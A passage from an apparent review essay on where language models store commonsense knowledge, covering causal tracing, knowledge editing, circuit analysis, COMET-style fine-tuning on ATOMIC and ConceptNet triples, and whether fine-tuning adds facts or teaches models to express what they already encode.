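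Neither reading supports the whole conclusion. Similarity was near zero in the early and middle feed-forward layers for commonsense, and in all but the middle layers for encyclopedic facts. If low similarity means a large contribution, the commonsense result agrees with the tracing, but the middle layers would contribute least to encyclopedic facts, which contradicts both Meng and colleagues and the paper's own maps. If low similarity means a small contribution, the encyclopedic result makes sense, but commonsense would depend on the later layers. On either reading, a large change to a vector may be unrelated to the fact in question.

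In the paper's editing experiments, changing feed-forward layers worked better than changing attention layers. The method scored 60.3 for inserting new answers into GPT-J when it edited both kinds of layer, 58.5 when it edited only feed-forward layers, and 18.8 when it edited only attention layers. The researchers call attention crucial because of the 1.8 points gained by editing it as well as the feed-forward layers. Choosing the layers separately for each prompt helped more than adding attention did. Without this step, the score for carrying new knowledge over to related prompts fell from 41.7 to 31.5, so the best place to edit may vary between everyday facts.

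Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, give a better reason to look for commonsense knowledge in attention. An attention layer has several units, called attention heads (unrelated to the heads of triples), that work in parallel. The BERT model they used has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For each head, they checked which word in a CommonsenseQA question the correct answer was most strongly linked to. If the question is about a bird and the answer is "countryside", the head passes when the strongest link goes to "bird", because ConceptNet connects the two.

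Before any fine-tuning, the best head passed on 46.8% of the questions, compared with 10.5% for random links. Fine-tuning on CommonsenseQA raised this only to 49.2%, though the average over all 144 heads rose from 12.4% to 17.4%. Unlike in GPT-2, the strongest pattern was already present after pretraining. For 11 of 13 relations the best head was in layer 8 or 9, well above the middle of the network, and for the other two it was in layer 4. Some relations had as few as nine questions, so the best of 144 heads could score well by chance. The question concept is also often the main noun in the question, so a head might attend to it more than to words like "where" without encoding anything about birds. Even a genuine link shows only that attention connects the two words, and the knowledge that makes the connection useful could be elsewhere.

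The results of a tracing study also depend on which words it corrupts. In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) added noise to the words that express the relation, such as "is located in", instead of the subject. Across 1,207 encyclopedic statements, they found effects in higher feed-forward layers and in middle-to-upper attention layers, and concluded that models store relations separately from entities. But their editing results in GPT-2 XL suggest that the separation is incomplete, because 96% of the changes made through the entity also appeared when they tested the relation, though only 28% carried over in the other direction.

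Other studies that trace relations point to lower layers. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) places them in the fifth feed-forward layer. Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, examined two newer 32-layer models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Information about the subject was concentrated on the subject's own tokens in layers 0–14, and information about the relation on its tokens in layers 0–10. Information about the answer appeared at the end of the prompt from layer 15 onwards. This held whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence. Wang and Xu compare the process to a function defined by the relation, with the subject as input and the answer as output. They studied encyclopedic facts rather than commonsense knowledge, but their result shows that recall can involve several parts of a network and still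 follow a consistent order.

### Does a traced location matter?

Gupta and colleagues used tracing to decide which layers to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the success of such edits confirms that tracing finds where a model stores a fact. For 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly, they traced each fact and then used ROME to overwrite it at each of nine layers. If tracing does find where a fact is stored, edits should work better in layers where that fact has a large tracing effect.

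Tracing effects barely predict how well an edit works. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. In layer 6, where this model is usually edited, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to overwrite. Edits achieved more than 96% of the maximum possible change, on average, in every tested layer except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and using three other editing methods, and the tracing effect never explained more than about another 3% of the variation. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

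Tracing shows where information about the answer is present as the model reads a sentence, while editing shows where a change can alter that answer. These places may differ because each layer adds to a running total, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what several others contribute. Hase and colleagues raised this objection after testing only encyclopedic facts, but it also applies to the commonsense results. Gupta and colleagues improved results on PEP3k by editing layers 1–5, 3–5 or 6–8, depending on which word they edited. Editing the verb worked best on PEP3k, and editing the object worked best on 20Q. These results show that early layers are a good place to make changes, but not that the original judgement was there. Similarly, the weak results from editing only attention layers in GPT-J don't show that attention held no commonsense knowledge.

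Another difficulty is that a layer may matter for commonsense because it matters for every task. A circuit is a small set of a model's parts that together produce a particular behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and school science questions, from five open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They asked whether the same parts recurred across examples of a task, and whether switching off a task's circuit harmed that task more than switching off another task's circuit did.

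When circuits were built from attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, about 89% of a typical example's circuit recurred across the task, but switching off a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's. When they were built from individual neurons (single key-value memories, in Geva and colleagues' terms), the difference in accuracy loss was 29.4 points, but only about 4% of an example's circuit recurred. A second method of finding circuits gave the same contrast but often chose different parts. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less than the circuits that the first method, which produced these figures, found for different tasks.

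Li and Subramani found 17 parts common to all six tasks in one Llama model, and 14 of them were whole feed-forward layers. Gupta and colleagues traced commonsense tasks to early feed-forward layers, which are similarly large parts, so the model may use those layers for almost any sentence. One could check by switching off the same layers during an unrelated task, such as arithmetic.

### What "stored" can mean

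Given these results, "the model stores this fact in layer 5" could mean that the vectors in layer 5 carry information about the fact, or that changing layer 5 would change the answer. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, proposes a more demanding meaning, based on the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge. All the answers that depend on the fact must share one internal cause, though the fact need not have a specific location in the network.

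Davies places tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A system like Cyc has explicit knowledge, because an engineer can look up the rule it uses. A system merely conforms to a rule if its answers happen to match it. Two networks might both complete every sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris", one by memorising each sentence separately and the other by sending all of them through a shared mechanism. Only the second has tacit knowledge of where the tower is. An intervention can distinguish them, because changing the shared mechanism alters every answer about the tower, while changing one memorised sentence alters only that sentence.

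Davies sets three conditions. The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings, inputs with related meanings must share an internal cause, and they must also share some physical property that leads the system to treat them alike. He thought neural networks failed the last condition because a network represents "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding argues that it's enough for the representations to be close together, as they are in modern language models. As evidence of a shared cause, she cites Meng and colleagues' edits, which usually carried over to rephrased prompts and mostly left other facts unchanged. She calls this evidence preliminary and notes Hase and colleagues' objection.

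ROME uses the subject's name as its key, and the rephrased prompts in Meng and colleagues' main test set always keep that name. An edit that makes the model respond to "Eiffel Tower" with "Rome" will therefore carry over to many prompts containing "Eiffel Tower", even if the original network had memorised each sentence separately. So the edit's success is better evidence about the new mechanism than about the one it replaced.

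Commonsense paraphrases are a harder test because they can change every word. Someone who learns that "soil absorbs oil" doesn't need to learn separately that "dirt soaks up oil" or "ground takes in oil", but an edit tied to one word may not carry over to these paraphrases. The verb edits that corrected 88% of GPT-2 XL's mistakes on PEP3k hardly improved its judgements of the paraphrases. Either the model's judgements of the original statements and their paraphrases had no shared cause, or the edits missed it.

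## How does fine-tuning on triples work, and how much does it improve what a model states?

Gupta and colleagues edited a few layers to correct particular statements. Fine-tuning on triples instead adjusts parameters throughout the network, using hundreds of thousands of facts. The aim is a model that can also state facts about heads outside its training data. *COMET* (Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, fine-tuning one copy of the first GPT model, a 12-block predecessor of GPT-2, on ATOMIC and another on ConceptNet.

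### Turning a triple into training text

GPT takes a single sequence of tokens as input, so Bosselut and colleagues wrote each triple as one sequence, with the head first, then the relation and the tail. They padded shorter heads with filler tokens so that the relation always started at the same position.

They represented relations differently in the two copies. For ATOMIC, each relation became one new token with a random starting vector, so the model had to learn from the triples alone that xIntent, for example, introduces the reason why X did something. For ConceptNet, they spelled the relation out in words, so that IsA became "is a", and the model could use what it had already learned about those words. Human raters approved of the ConceptNet output about equally often either way (91.7% with words, 92.1% with new tokens). The two versions could still differ on unusual questions, such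 as what a dove symbolises, where the version with words gave "purity" and the version with new tokens gave "submarine".

Training then works like ordinary next-word prediction, except that the loss counts only the tokens of the tail:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(t_j \mid h, r, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

Here $h$ is the head, $r$ is the relation and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the tokens of the tail. The model takes the head and relation as input, but the loss covers only its predictions of the tail tokens. It therefore learns to complete a triple rather than to predict which events the crowdworkers wrote about.

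Take (take a nap, Causes, have energy), with invented probabilities. Suppose that after "take a nap causes" the model gives "have" a probability of 0.2, and that after "take a nap causes have" it gives "energy" 0.5. Using natural logarithms, the loss is

$$-\log 0.2 - \log 0.5 \approx 1.61 + 0.69 = 2.30.$$

If training raises the two probabilities to 0.4 and 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.92 + 0.22 = 1.14, and the probability of the whole tail rises from 0.10 to 0.32. That probability can't get close to 1 if the data also contain other tails for the same head and relation, such as "feel rested", because the model has to divide its probability among them.

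ATOMIC supplied about 710,000 training triples. Bosselut and colleagues trained for at most 50,000 steps of 64 triples each, which is about four and a half passes through the data. One model learned all nine relations. Training a separate model for each relation gave nearly the same scores on automatic tests.

To use the fine-tuned model, someone enters a head and a relation. The model gives a probability for every possible first token of the tail, and a decoding rule picks one. The process repeats with that token added, until the model produces an end marker. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token. For "X eats pancakes", the ATOMIC model generated "satisfied" as how X feels. For "X murders Y's wife", it generated "to hide the body" as what X will want. It also generated "to be mean" as the reason someone "spoils somebody rotten", perhaps because "spoils"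 and "rotten" usually appear in unpleasant contexts.

### One tail or ten

Bosselut and colleagues tested the ATOMIC model on 100 events absent from its training data, using all nine relations for each event. Five crowdworkers judged whether each generated triple was valid. The score is the percentage of all judgements that were positive, rather than the percentage of triples accepted. With greedy decoding the model scored 77.5%, and human-written ATOMIC triples scored 86.2%.

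The table shows the results by relation. X is the person the event is about, and the relations starting with "o" are about other people. The third column gives the score when the model wrote ten tails instead of one.

| Relation | Question it answers | One tail | Ten tails | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xReact | How does X feel afterwards? | 92.2% | 76.2% | 95.2% |
| xIntent | Why did X do it? | 89.6% | 68.3% | 91.4% |
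| xWant | What does X want to do next? | 89.4% | 75.2% | 90.9% |
| xNeed | What did X need to do first? | 85.6% | 64.2% | 82.0% |
| oWant | What do others want to do next? | 80.0% | 44.5% | 83.1% |
| xAttr | How might one describe X? | 77.0% | 57.5% | 78.4% |
| oReact | How do others feel afterwards? | 69.8% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| oEffect | What happens to others? | 61.2% | 29.0% | 84.6% |
| xEffect | What happens to X? | 53.0% | 55.5% | 83.9% |
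| Average | | 77.5% | 56.5% | 86.2% |

When the model writes one tail, about nine-tenths of the gap between it and the human-written triples comes from the two relations about effects and the one about other people's feelings. On the other six relations, the model is within about 3 points of the crowdworkers or ahead of them, though a difference of that size means little with only 100 tails per relation. X's own feelings may be easy because "happy" or "satisfied" fits many events. An effect depends more on the details of the event, and the relations about other people require the model to work out whether the event affects anyone else.

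Most events have more than one consequence, so a user will often want several tails. Beam search produces them by keeping the most probable partial tails at each step and extending each one. When it keeps ten, the average score falls to 56.5%, so a user has to check the output and discard nearly half of it. Picking each token at random from the ten most probable scores lower, at 43.6%.

Asking for ten tails probably lowers quality by less than this drop in scores suggests. Many ATOMIC events involve only X, so the right answer for other people is "none", and ten different tails can include "none" only once. This lowers the scores for the three relations about other people. The raters also had a different task for the ten tails. They saw all ten together and ticked the valid ones, but they saw a greedy tail by itself and answered yes or no.

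Changing the task to a checklist probably affected how people answered and caused some of the drop in scores between one tail and two. With two tails, the average was 63.3%. If the first was as good as the greedy tail, the second was valid only about 49% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the remaining eight of the ten tails were valid about 55% of the time, and there is no obvious reason for the third to tenth choices to be better than the second.

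Even with ten tails, the model did better than both a copy of itself without pretraining and the earlier networks that Sap and colleagues had trained on ATOMIC, the best of which scored 47.9%.

The ConceptNet model scored 91.7% with greedy decoding on 1,200 pairs of heads and relations, compared with 63.9% for the better of two older designs. This test was easier because its triples were the ones ConceptNet marked as most reliable, and their heads could also appear in the training data. About 40% of the model's outputs were exact copies of training triples. Bosselut and colleagues wrote that their models approach human performance on both graphs, but they had people rate human-written triples only for ATOMIC.

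### Testing on heads the model has not seen

Hwang and colleagues used a head-disjoint split for every graph they tested, including ConceptNet, so no head appeared in both the training and test sets. Suppose the data contain the invented triples (X adopts a cat, xNeed, to visit a shelter) and (X adopts a cat, xWant, to buy cat food). A random split could put the first in the training set and the second in the test set, so the model would already have learned something about the event from the triples. A head-disjoint split puts both in the same set. If that is the test set, the model has to combine what it learned about cats in pretraining with what it learned about each relation from other triples.

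The split allows similar heads to appear in both the training and test sets. For example, "X adopts a dog" could be in the training data and "X adopts a cat" in the test. In their paper on *kogito*, a software toolkit for knowledge models, Ismayilzada and Bosselut (2023) report an overlap of about 80% between the words in ATOMIC 2020's training heads and those in a held-out set. So the test shows that a model can handle new heads, but most of those heads are made of familiar words.

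Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and BART separately on each graph. GPT-2 XL made one pass through the training data, about 1.08 million triples for ATOMIC 2020. Each fine-tuned model then wrote one tail for each of 5,000 test pairs from the graph it was trained on. For comparison, the untuned GPT-2 XL received the same pairs as plain English prompts without examples. Crowdworkers rated the output the same way as the stored triples, whose acceptance rates are in the last column.

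| Acceptance rate on | GPT-2 XL, untuned | GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned | BART, fine-tuned | Human-written triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020 | 36.6% | 72.5% | 84.5% | 91.3% |
| ATOMIC | 38.3% | 64.1% | 83.1% | 88.5% |
| ConceptNet | 50.3% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 88.6% |

On ATOMIC 2020, fine-tuning roughly doubled the share of acceptable statements from GPT-2 XL, and BART came within 7 points of the human-written triples. These are large gains for models that had not trained on any of the test heads. (Fine-tuning on the much noisier TransOMCS did not help.)

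GPT-3 reached 73.0% on ATOMIC 2020 without fine-tuning, using prompts that each included five examples of the relation. That is about the same as the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and 11.5 points below the fine-tuned BART, although GPT-3 has about 400 times as many parameters as BART. For someone in 2020 who wanted a reliable source of everyday inferences, a small fine-tuned model was therefore a better choice than prompting the largest model available. The result doesn't show that BART had more commonsense knowledge than GPT-3, because BART had trained on over a million triples while GPT-3 had only the few examples in each prompt.

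The experiment didn't test GPT-2 XL with five examples in its prompt, which makes the first column of the table hard to interpret. Cao and colleagues found with BERT that examples can raise a score just by showing what type of answer the tester wants. Without examples or fine-tuning, a model may continue the prompt with, for instance, the next sentence of a story instead of a short phrase about PersonX. Some of the gain from 36.6% to 72.5% must come from learning the expected form of answer, and the table doesn't show how much.

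Hwang and colleagues also scored the tails automatically by how closely their wording matched the crowdworkers' tails. On one common measure, ROUGE-L, where 1 is a perfect match, the untuned GPT-2 XL scored 0.10, GPT-3 0.26, the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL 0.49 and BART 0.50. Raters accepted tails from GPT-3 and the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL equally often, but the fine-tuned model scored nearly twice as high because fine-tuning had taught it to write like an ATOMIC crowdworker. The fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and BART had almost the same score, although raters preferred BART by 12 points. A study that compares fine-tuned models with prompted ones only by word overlap will therefore favour the fine-tuned ones, regardless of how much commonsense knowledge either model has.

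BART's lead over GPT-2 XL is surprising, since BART is less than a third of the size. BART was pretrained on more text (160 gigabytes, compared with 40), and its design lets it read the head in both directions. But Hwang and colleagues also tried a range of training settings for BART and report only one for GPT-2 XL. The older COMET results are another reason to suspect that GPT-2 XL could have done better. On ATOMIC, the much smaller original GPT scored 77.5% after several passes through the data, while GPT-2 XL scored 64.1% after one. The two studies calculated scores from ratings differently, but human-written triples scored similarly in both (86.2% and 88.5%), so stricter scoring is unlikely to explain the 13-point gap.

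### Why some relations gain more than others

Fine-tuning raised GPT-2 XL's acceptance rate by 24 points on ConceptNet and by 36 on ATOMIC 2020. Hwang and colleagues attribute the difference to how often people write down each kind of fact. ConceptNet contains many facts that text states outright, such as that a mango is a fruit, while ATOMIC's facts about motives and reactions mostly go unstated. A model would therefore learn to express more of ConceptNet from pretraining alone and gain less from fine-tuning on triples.

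The untuned model's scores support this, since it reached 50.3% on ConceptNet and only 36.6% on ATOMIC 2020. The gains support it less well. The original ATOMIC is entirely about social life, yet GPT-2 XL gained only 26 points on it, hardly more than on ConceptNet. A model that starts higher also has less room to improve. If the acceptance rate of the human-written triples is the ceiling, fine-tuning closed 66% of the gap on ATOMIC 2020, 63% on ConceptNet and 51% on ATOMIC. By that measure, fine-tuning worked about as well on ConceptNet as on ATOMIC 2020, and ConceptNet's gain was smaller mostly because the untuned model already did better there. The gains on ATOMIC and ConceptNet differ widely (45 points and 25) only if one subtracts the untuned GPT-2 XL's score from the fine-tuned BART's, which mixes the effect of fine-tuning with the difference between the two models.

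The most striking case is HinderedBy, the relation for things that could prevent an event. To collect these triples, Hwang and colleagues turned each ATOMIC event into a goal and asked crowdworkers why X might be unable to achieve it. If X wants to adopt a cat, for example, X might be allergic to cats, have no pet shops nearby or have a landlord who doesn't allow pets. On the 378 test triples with this relation, raters accepted 1.3% (about five) of the tails that the untuned GPT-2 XL wrote and 85% of those that BART wrote after fine-tuning. Hwang and colleagues take this as evidence that people who build knowledge graphs should concentrate on the kinds of fact that models cannot already state.

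But 1.3% seems too low to reflect missing knowledge alone. Being ill, tired or short of money gets in the way of almost any plan, so a model that just named common obstacles would often be right. (Crowdworkers were told not to give death as an answer because it hinders every goal.) A score near zero suggests that GPT-2 XL mostly didn't name obstacles, perhaps because of the prompt. Raters saw the relation as "can be hindered by", and if the model's prompt used similar wording, it had to continue something like "PersonX adopts a cat can be hindered by", which is ungrammatical.

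The 85% is less impressive for the same reason, since a vague obstacle could pass. The published examples are at least somewhat specific. For "PersonX accepts PersonY's apology", BART wrote "PersonX is too angry" and the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL wrote "PersonX is stubborn". The crowdworker answered that PersonY hadn't apologised, which requires more thought about what accepting an apology involves. GPT-2 XL also named a sensible obstacle after fine-tuning, which suggests that the improvement did not come only from switching to BART.

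A large gain from fine-tuning on a relation can mean that the model learned little about it in pretraining, or that the relation is hard to phrase as a natural prompt. Both probably apply to HinderedBy.

### Knowledge models in use

A knowledge model takes a head and a relation as input, but a program that deals with people has to work with ordinary text. Ismayilzada and Bosselut's toolkit converts the text in four steps. It picks out phrases that could serve as heads, matches each to suitable relations, uses the knowledge model to generate tails, and filters out tails that don't fit the original text. From "PersonX becomes a great basketball player", it can infer that PersonX needs to practise a lot and is athletic. The filter is necessary because a phrase loses its context outside its sentence. Given only the word "player", the model can generate the inference that a player plays video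 games.

Other researchers have used such inferences to write sarcastic replies, plan stories and interpret figures of speech. For example, a program can interpret "Love is like a unicorn" as "Love is rare" by looking up the properties of unicorns, one of which is rarity.

Chatbots that respond to people's feelings also still use the 2020 version of COMET. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (Qi, 2026) uses it to infer what a speaker intended, needed, wants and feels, and what will happen to them as a result. The system makes these inferences once from the conversation and once from a short description of the situation. A separate network then weights the inferences by their estimated relevance and uses them to generate each word of the reply. Qi reports that the system recognises emotions more accurately and gives more varied replies than an earlier system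 that also used COMET. Because both systems used COMET, the improvement comes from how Qi's system handles the inferences and is little evidence of how much COMET itself contributes.

A knowledge model can also score triples instead of generating them. The training loss measures how improbable a given tail is under the model, so a tester can compute the loss for several candidate tails and choose the one with the lowest. *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (2025) uses the BART version of COMET this way, as a baseline for a newer method.

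The largest commercial use in this literature is at Amazon, where *COSMO* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to explain what shoppers do. The head of each triple is a shopping event, such as a search for "winter coat" that ended in the purchase of a long-sleeved puffer coat. The relation might be capableOf, and the tail "provide high-level warmth". An older language model wrote candidate tails, and annotators judged 30,000 of them. They rated only 35% of the explanations for searches as typical reasons to buy the product, and only 9% of those for pairs of products bought together. Most of the rest were implausible, which for pairs of products was mainly because the model had explained only one of the two purchases. A smaller share were plausible but not typical, as when someone buys an Apple watch to tell the time. Yu and colleagues trained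 their model to write the typical explanations and to predict the annotators' judgements.

Amazon used the output to suggest ways of narrowing a search, so that "camping" could lead to air mattresses and then to mattresses for lakeside camping. In a trial lasting several months on about 10% of its US traffic, sales rose by 0.7% and use of the navigation feature by 8%. Those figures are for the whole feature, so they don't show how much of the gain came from fine-tuning the model.

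COSMO is trained very differently from the original COMET. It needed 30,000 human judgements, whereas ATOMIC needed 877,000 human-written triples, and its training examples are plain-English instructions instead of bare sequences of head, relation and tail.

Both of these systems use fairly old base models, BART from 2019 and LLaMA from 2023. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 leave the language model untuned. *E-CARE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a Huawei system for the same kind of shopping problem, avoids fine-tuning and human annotation because of their cost. It stores a large model's reasoning in a graph in advance, and the recommendation system then uses the graph. *MMCOMET* (2026), despite its name, is a knowledge graph rather than a knowledge model. It adds pictures to ATOMIC 2020, giving nearly a million triples with images that a program can look up as needed.

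A newer model prompted for everyday facts can still get many of them wrong. *Commonsense on Demand* (2025) had two open-weight models write commonsense statements to help decide whether one sentence follows from another, and scored each model by subtracting the percentage of wrong statements from the percentage of correct ones. On two collections of sentence pairs, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored +28 and +14. Llama 3.1 70B scored −12 and −25, so it wrote more wrong statements than correct ones, even though it has about 160 times as many parameters as the BART version of COMET. These scores can't be compared directly with COMET's, because the statements had to bear on a particular pair of sentences, while COMET's tails only had to be plausible.

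## Does fine-tuning add knowledge or teach the model to state what it already holds?

Fine-tuning on ATOMIC 2020 raised GPT-2 XL's acceptance rate from 36.6% to 72.5%. The triples may have taught the model new facts, along with patterns it could apply to new heads. Or the model may have learned the facts in pretraining, and the triples only taught it what kind of statement to produce. Da, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) argue for the second explanation in *Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models*, describing fine-tuning as learning an "interface" to knowledge the model already encodes.

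If fine-tuning adds the knowledge, a model should need many triples, keep improving as it sees more, and do fairly well without pretraining. If fine-tuning only teaches the model to state what it already holds, a handful of triples should be enough, and a model without pretraining should fail because it has no knowledge to state. Both explanations can be partly true, to degrees that may differ between models.

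### What 69 triples can do

Da and colleagues drew three triples at random for each of the 23 relations in ATOMIC 2020, 69 in all, and fine-tuned T5-11B on them. T5-11B is the 11-billion-parameter model in a 2019 Google family trained to restore missing stretches of text. They wrote each relation as a phrase, so that AtLocation became "You are likely to find ... in ...". They went through the triples three times in batches of four, or about 50 parameter updates, and repeated the experiment with five different samples. They tested the model on heads that did not appear in the training triples and used Hwang and colleagues' rating procedure.

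| Acceptance rate | No examples | Three examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned on 69 triples | Fine-tuned on the whole training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 36.6% | 37.5% | 40.1% | 72.5% |
| T5-11B (11 billion) | not rated | not rated | 75.7% | 86.4% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 39.9% | 71.7% | not tested | not tested |

T5-11B reached 75.7% when trained on about one in 15,000 of the training triples, and training on the full set added only 10.7 points. The small set included three examples of AtLocation, which can't teach a model where nails are found, but T5-11B answered "in wall" for a nail. It also wrote that someone who wants to learn to swim isn't confident in the water. Unless such answers are lucky guesses, the knowledge behind them must come from pretraining.

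GPT-3's result is even clearer evidence, because examples in a prompt don't change the model's parameters. Three examples raised its acceptance rate by 32 points, nearly as much as fine-tuning on the whole graph raised GPT-2 XL's. So a score near 40% without examples is a very poor measure of how much a model encodes.

We can't say how much of the 75.7% came from fine-tuning, because T5-11B has no comparable score from before it. Da and colleagues thought it unfair to test T5 without examples, since it never learned to continue a text. They had it fill in several blanks instead, and they give only word-overlap scores for that test. On ROUGE-L, it scored 0.07 that way and 0.21 after fine-tuning on 69 triples. (The paper's appendix gives a higher score for 69 triples, but that score is identical to the main results for 690, so the label is probably a mistake.)

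GPT-2 XL fits the interface explanation less well. Training on the same 69 triples raised its acceptance rate by 3.5 points, about a tenth of the gain from training on the whole graph. GPT-2 XL may have encoded much less than T5-11B and had to learn the rest from the triples, or a smaller model may need more examples to learn the interface. Its ROUGE-L score was only 0.14 after 69 triples, compared with 0.49 after the whole graph, so it had barely begun to write in the crowdworkers' style. Its low acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that it lacked the facts, but the ROUGE-L scores don't show that the later gain came from pretraining.

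Results from the fully trained models also support both views. GPT-2 XL trained on a million triples still scored below T5-11B trained on only 69, which is hard to explain if triples supply most of the knowledge. But BART reached 84.5% after training on the whole graph, only 2 points behind T5-11B. If nearly all the knowledge came from pretraining, one might expect T5-11B, which is 25 times as large, to have a bigger lead.

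Da and colleagues also trained on 690 and 6,900 triples, but they report only word-overlap scores for these, so we can't tell whether the acceptance rate levels off somewhere between 69 triples and a million. T5-11B's ROUGE-L was 0.21 with 69 triples, 0.26 with 690, 0.40 with 6,900 and 0.50 with the whole graph. Much of this increase must come from learning the graph's style. The smallest T5, with 60 million parameters, scored 0.36 with 6,900 triples, well above T5-11B with 690, and it seems unlikely that the smaller model had more commonsense knowledge.

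### Why the wording of the relation matters

If the model has already learned what phrases like "is used for" mean, writing relations in words should make the interface easier to learn. Da and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning T5-11B in two further ways. In one, each relation was a new symbol with a random starting vector, as in the original COMET for ATOMIC. In the other, they kept the phrases but swapped them between relations, so that a phrase about location might come before something a person wants. The table shows ROUGE-L scores.

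| How the input expresses the relation | 69 triples | 690 triples | 6,900 triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right phrase | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| A new symbol | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Another relation's phrase | not tested | 0.14 | not tested |

With the right phrases, the model needed about a tenth as many triples to reach the same score. Swapped phrases did worse than meaningless symbols, presumably because the model first had to unlearn what the words normally mean. So the benefit comes from the meaning of the phrases, which the model learned in pretraining, and not just from the use of ordinary words. Paraphrasing the right phrases lowered the score with 690 triples only from 0.26 to 0.25.

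This is good evidence that fine-tuning partly teaches the model what kind of answer each relation requires. It is weaker evidence about whether fine-tuning adds facts, because a model could interpret "is used for" correctly and still lack the information about what a trowel is for. The advantage may also disappear with enough training data, as it did when Bosselut and colleagues trained on 100,000 ConceptNet triples.

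The position of the blank matters too. In *The Maskability Index*, Pouramini and Afsharizadeh (2026) fine-tuned T5-base, one of the smaller T5 models, on a few ATOMIC 2020 triples per relation in two formats. One marked the missing tail with the blank that T5 had learned to fill during pretraining, and the other had the model continue the text. They then averaged the ranks of a correct tail's tokens in the model's predictions. For a person who works as a waitress, for instance, the three tokens of "to earn money" ranked 1, 53 and 1, an average of about 18.

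With five training examples, the format with a blank improved the average rank by 35–48% for six relations with short tails, such as AtLocation and xAttr. For xIntent, whose tails are usually longer phrases, it made the average rank 66% worse. Both formats presented the same facts, so the difference shows how much a model's answers depend on the format. However, Pouramini and Afsharizadeh point out that a very common token such as "to" can distort these averages, and most xIntent tails begin with "to".

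### Which parameters change

Da and colleagues also base an argument on which parts of the network fine-tuning changes. Geva and colleagues had described feed-forward layers as memories, so those layers should change if fine-tuning adds facts, while the changes should mostly be elsewhere if it teaches the model to express facts it already holds.

They measured change in two main ways. Let $\Theta^{PT}$ be a table of parameters after pretraining and $\Theta^{FT}$ the same table after fine-tuning, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. The absolute change is the average amount by which a parameter moved:

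$$d_{\ell_1} = \frac{1}{mn}\,\lVert \Theta^{FT} - \Theta^{PT} \rVert_1$$

The angular change ignores a row's length and measures how far its direction turned. If $a_k$ is row $k$ before fine-tuning, $b_k$ is the same row afterwards and $\theta_k$ is the angle between them, then

$$d_{ang} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\theta_k}{\pi}, \qquad \cos\theta_k = \frac{a_k \cdot b_k}{|a_k|\,|b_k|}.$$

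The angular change is 0 if no row turned and 0.5 if every row turned by a right angle. It can be small when the absolute change is large, and vice versa. If fine-tuning doubles the row (3, 4) to (6, 8), the absolute change is 3.5 but the angular change is 0, because the row responds to the same inputs as before, only more strongly. If fine-tuning moves (0.03, 0.04) to (0.04, −0.03), the absolute change is only 0.04, but the angular change is 0.5 and the row now responds to different inputs.

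T5 has two stacks of blocks, an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. When T5-Large (770 million parameters) was fine-tuned, most of the absolute change was in the decoder, especially its later blocks. The tables that attention uses to match and copy information (its keys and values) changed most, and the feed-forward layers changed relatively little. Da and colleagues concluded that the model was learning to express commonsense knowledge and didn't need to alter what it had stored.

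Other results from Da and colleagues weaken this conclusion. In T5-11B, some early feed-forward tables had a small absolute change but a large angular one, and they acknowledge that such tables may contain dimensions critical for the task. The clearest difference between training with phrases and training with symbols was also in feed-forward tables, in the second and fourth layers of the decoder. Their third measure was how evenly the change was spread over the parameters. In the feed-forward layers of larger models, a smaller share of the parameters accounted for most of the change, which would also lower the average.

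The average change in a model's parameters can't show whether fine-tuning added facts. Meng and colleagues' ROME inserts a fact by changing a single feed-forward weight matrix, which would barely affect the average across all the network's feed-forward parameters. Da and colleagues also didn't compare their results with training that certainly adds facts, such as fine-tuning on triples about invented objects. If attention parameters changed most in that training too, the pattern wouldn't show whether the ATOMIC triples added knowledge.

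### What the triples teach without pretraining

In 2019, Bosselut and colleagues trained a copy of COMET on the same triples, but started from random parameters instead of the pretrained GPT. On ATOMIC, with ten tails per question, raters approved 49.5% of this copy's tails and 56.5% of the pretrained model's. On ConceptNet, with one tail per question, they approved 83.5% and 91.7%. The model trained only on triples therefore came within 7 or 8 points of the one first trained on a large collection of text.

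Both scores are weaker evidence against the interface explanation than they seem, because they are easier to reach than they look. In the ConceptNet test, 64% of the outputs from the model without pretraining were exact copies of training triples, compared with 41% for the pretrained model, and a copied triple counts as fully correct if it is true. In the ATOMIC test, all the heads were new, so the model couldn't copy whole triples, but more than 90% of the tails it wrote appeared word for word in the training data. A model can learn from the triples alone that "happy" is a common reaction and "to go home" a common wish, and such tails suit many events.

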